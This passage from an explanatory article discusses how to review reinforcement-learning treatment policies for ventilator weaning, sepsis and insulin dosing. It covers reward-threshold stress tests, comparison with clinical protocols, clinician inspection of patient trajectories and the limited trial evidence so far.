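In this example, the sharp cut-off in extubation recommendations comes from the oxygen limit in the reward. With a limit of 50%, recommendations fall by 41 percentage points as patients cross it, and with a limit of 40%, they fall by a similar amount at 40%. Without a limit, the policy becomes gradually more cautious, as we would expect if the risk of extubation rises steadily with the need for oxygen.

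Suppose instead that the fall stayed at 50% whatever limit the designer chose. The cause would then be in the records. Patients above 50% may do worse after extubation, or clinicians may have followed a 50% rule so closely that the records contain hardly any extubations above it. Counting those extubations can help the reviewer decide between the two explanations.

The reviewer also needs to know how much the policy changes between training runs when the limit stays the same. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups, using a method with a random starting point, and trained a policy on the result. When they repeated this from other starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. The designer should therefore train several policies with each limit. If the fall at 50% ranges from 37 to 45 points among policies with the 50% limit,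 and never exceeds 8 points among those without it, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

A threshold can influence the policy without causing a visible jump. If the program puts patients who need 48% and 52% oxygen in the same group, it has to give them the same recommendation, and the penalty affects both. A program that controls the oxygen setting might respond by turning the oxygen down to exactly 50% before extubation. The reviewer should compare all the treatments that the retrained policies recommend and the timing of extubation.

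Zhang and colleagues made a related comparison, but changed the whole reward instead of one threshold. They used 15,653 intensive care stays of patients with low blood pressure, and the program chose between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. One reward was for raising mean blood pressure, another for lowering the predicted risk of death, and a third for survival. The resulting policies were largely similar, which they take as a sign of robustness. But for one group whose pressure was only slightly low, the policy trained on the blood pressure reward recommended vasopressors, as clinicians usually do, while the other two recommended no treatment. These patients' lactate and urine output gave little cause for concern, so vasopressors made sense only if raising blood pressure was itself the goal.

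This kind of test shows where a recommendation came from, but not whether it is wrong. A limit of 50% might be good for patients even if the program got it entirely from the designer. In that case, the designer can't present it as something the program discovered.

### Compare the policy with the protocol

If a hospital already has a protocol, the reviewer should evaluate it as a separate policy, on the same patients and with the same estimator as the trained policy. Zhao asks for comparisons with simple rules and recognised clinical standards as well as with other learning algorithms. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), re-examines learned sepsis policies and also recommends comparing them with simple rules and with programs trained to imitate clinicians. Imitation is a demanding baseline, and in Chang and Kuo's ventilator benchmark it accounted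 for nearly all of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage.

Suppose a weaning policy and the hospital's guideline agree on 9,700 of 10,000 test decisions. Their overall scores will be almost the same, and we can learn little from a small difference between them. The claim that the policy treats patients as individuals depends on the other 300 decisions. If 240 of those only move extubation one step earlier or later, that leaves 60 real exceptions to the guideline.

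The reviewer can check whether the policy's exceptions share a feature that a clinician would recognise. For example, the patients it extubates at 55% oxygen may all have strong breathing muscles. The same exceptions should also reappear when the designer retrains the policy. If they differ each time, the policy has probably learned noise.

The outcomes of 60 patients are rarely enough to show whether the exceptions are good ones. Suppose clinicians sided with the policy for 30 of them, and three of those patients (10%) needed the breathing tube back, compared with six (20%) of the other 30. Chance could easily produce this difference. The exceptions are more useful for deciding what a trial should test.

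If the policy makes no stable exceptions to the written protocol, the hospital may as well use the protocol, which staff can read and check. If the policy disagrees with the protocol almost everywhere, and clinicians mostly follow the protocol, few patients will have received the treatment the policy recommends, so the records can't support a claim that the policy is better.

### Read patient records with clinicians

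A policy can score well on average and still give advice that a doctor would reject at once. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) describe a way to find such cases in *Trajectory Inspection*. They tried it on their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician, using 20,090 intensive care admissions.

The researchers selected patients for whom the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and patients for whom the model predicted a far better outcome than the real one. For each patient, they used the model to simulate five possible courses under the policy, then compared these with the actual measurements and the clinical notes.

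The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians had almost stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and most of her measurements were normal. The policy recommended a vasopressor and 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours. Doctors treating patients in the same state most often gave 30 millilitres and no vasopressor. The extra fluid would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs, which earlier scans had already suggested.

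The policy's choice came from very little data. Only six patients in that state had received the recommended doses, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 survived. If the aggressive treatment made no difference, there would still be a 60% chance of all six surviving.

The second patient had collapsed and was found to have advanced lung cancer. He died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. In all five simulations he survived 90 days, with only limited fluids and vasopressors. The model had no information about the cancer, and its reward did not account for his wishes.

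Ji and colleagues then checked whether these were isolated cases. They examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the policy's recommended action. Clinicians' usual choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87, often at a high dose. The simulated discharges were also unrealistic. Among simulated patients who left intensive care alive, 52.8% were still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

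They traced part of this to how the original researchers had prepared the data. Records stopped after 20 steps, and the last step led straight to 90-day survival or death, even if the patient was still in intensive care. From these records, the model learned that a patient in the middle of treatment might leave at any moment. The four-hour windows probably contributed too, because each one recorded the highest vasopressor dose even if staff had stopped the drug soon afterwards.

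The AI Clinician was trained without intermediate rewards, so leaving them out doesn't protect a policy from errors like these. When a policy is trained with them, the reviewer could print the reward for each step next to the patient's measurements. A clinician might then notice, for example, that the program earned points for a lower norepinephrine dose while the patient was dying.

Ji and colleagues use their two patients to raise questions about the model, not to prove it wrong. They chose the patients for being surprising, so the cases don't show how often the model gives bad advice. Clinicians can also misjudge unfamiliar advice that would have helped. With hand-built rewards, the opposite error matters more: clinicians may approve familiar advice that doesn't help. A policy that waits for 50% oxygen will look sensible to doctors who have always waited for 50%, so they are unlikely to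 question a threshold that came from their own protocol.

### Evidence from patients

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six rungs:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the task reflect the clinical problem? | Review by those affected; reasons for the states, actions and reward |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Checks for untried treatments, missing data and hidden differences between patients |
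| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several estimators, uncertainty, simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, altered assumptions, worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in daily care? | Silent trials, randomised trials, controlled introduction |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and repeated audits |

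A policy that has reached a higher stage of testing still needs the evidence from the lower ones. For example, even after a successful trial, researchers would still need to stress-test the policy by moving a threshold and retraining, because the trial wouldn't show which part of the reward produced the treatment. Zhao wants each study to name the highest stage it has reached, so that readers don't mistake a simulation for a clinical result. One inexpensive stage is silent deployment, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients but clinicians don't see them.

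Few policies have been tested in patients. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied only on past records and two used simulations. The other three each included a trial in people, for insulin dosing, deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. None of the three covered sepsis or ventilation.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the insulin system on records of 12,981 hospital patients. The reward depended on the patient's glucose, with the same target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL) for every patient. The system also learned to imitate doctors' doses. In a trial with 16 patients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

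This is useful early evidence that doctors can use the system in a hospital without obvious harm. But the trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened under ordinary care. The main outcome was also close to what the program had learned to control, so the trial doesn't show whether patients had fewer complications.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), including several members of the 2023 team, ran a randomised trial of an insulin advice system, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with senior specialists over five days. The difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to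 8.0) met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists. The review describes the system as driven by machine learning, a broader category than reinforcement learning, so the trial is only indirect evidence for learned policies.

Randomisation makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but time in range is still a sub-goal. The NICE-SUGAR trial shows that this matters, although its patients were critically ill and its intensive target was much lower.

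Trial results also depend on what clinicians do with the program's advice. They can accept, change or ignore a recommendation, so a trial tests the program and its users together. Zhao asks researchers to record when clinicians override the program and to plan how to analyse those decisions. If doctors follow the advice when it matches the protocol and overrule it when it doesn't, both groups of patients will receive much the same treatment, and researchers will learn almost nothing about the program's departures from the protocol.
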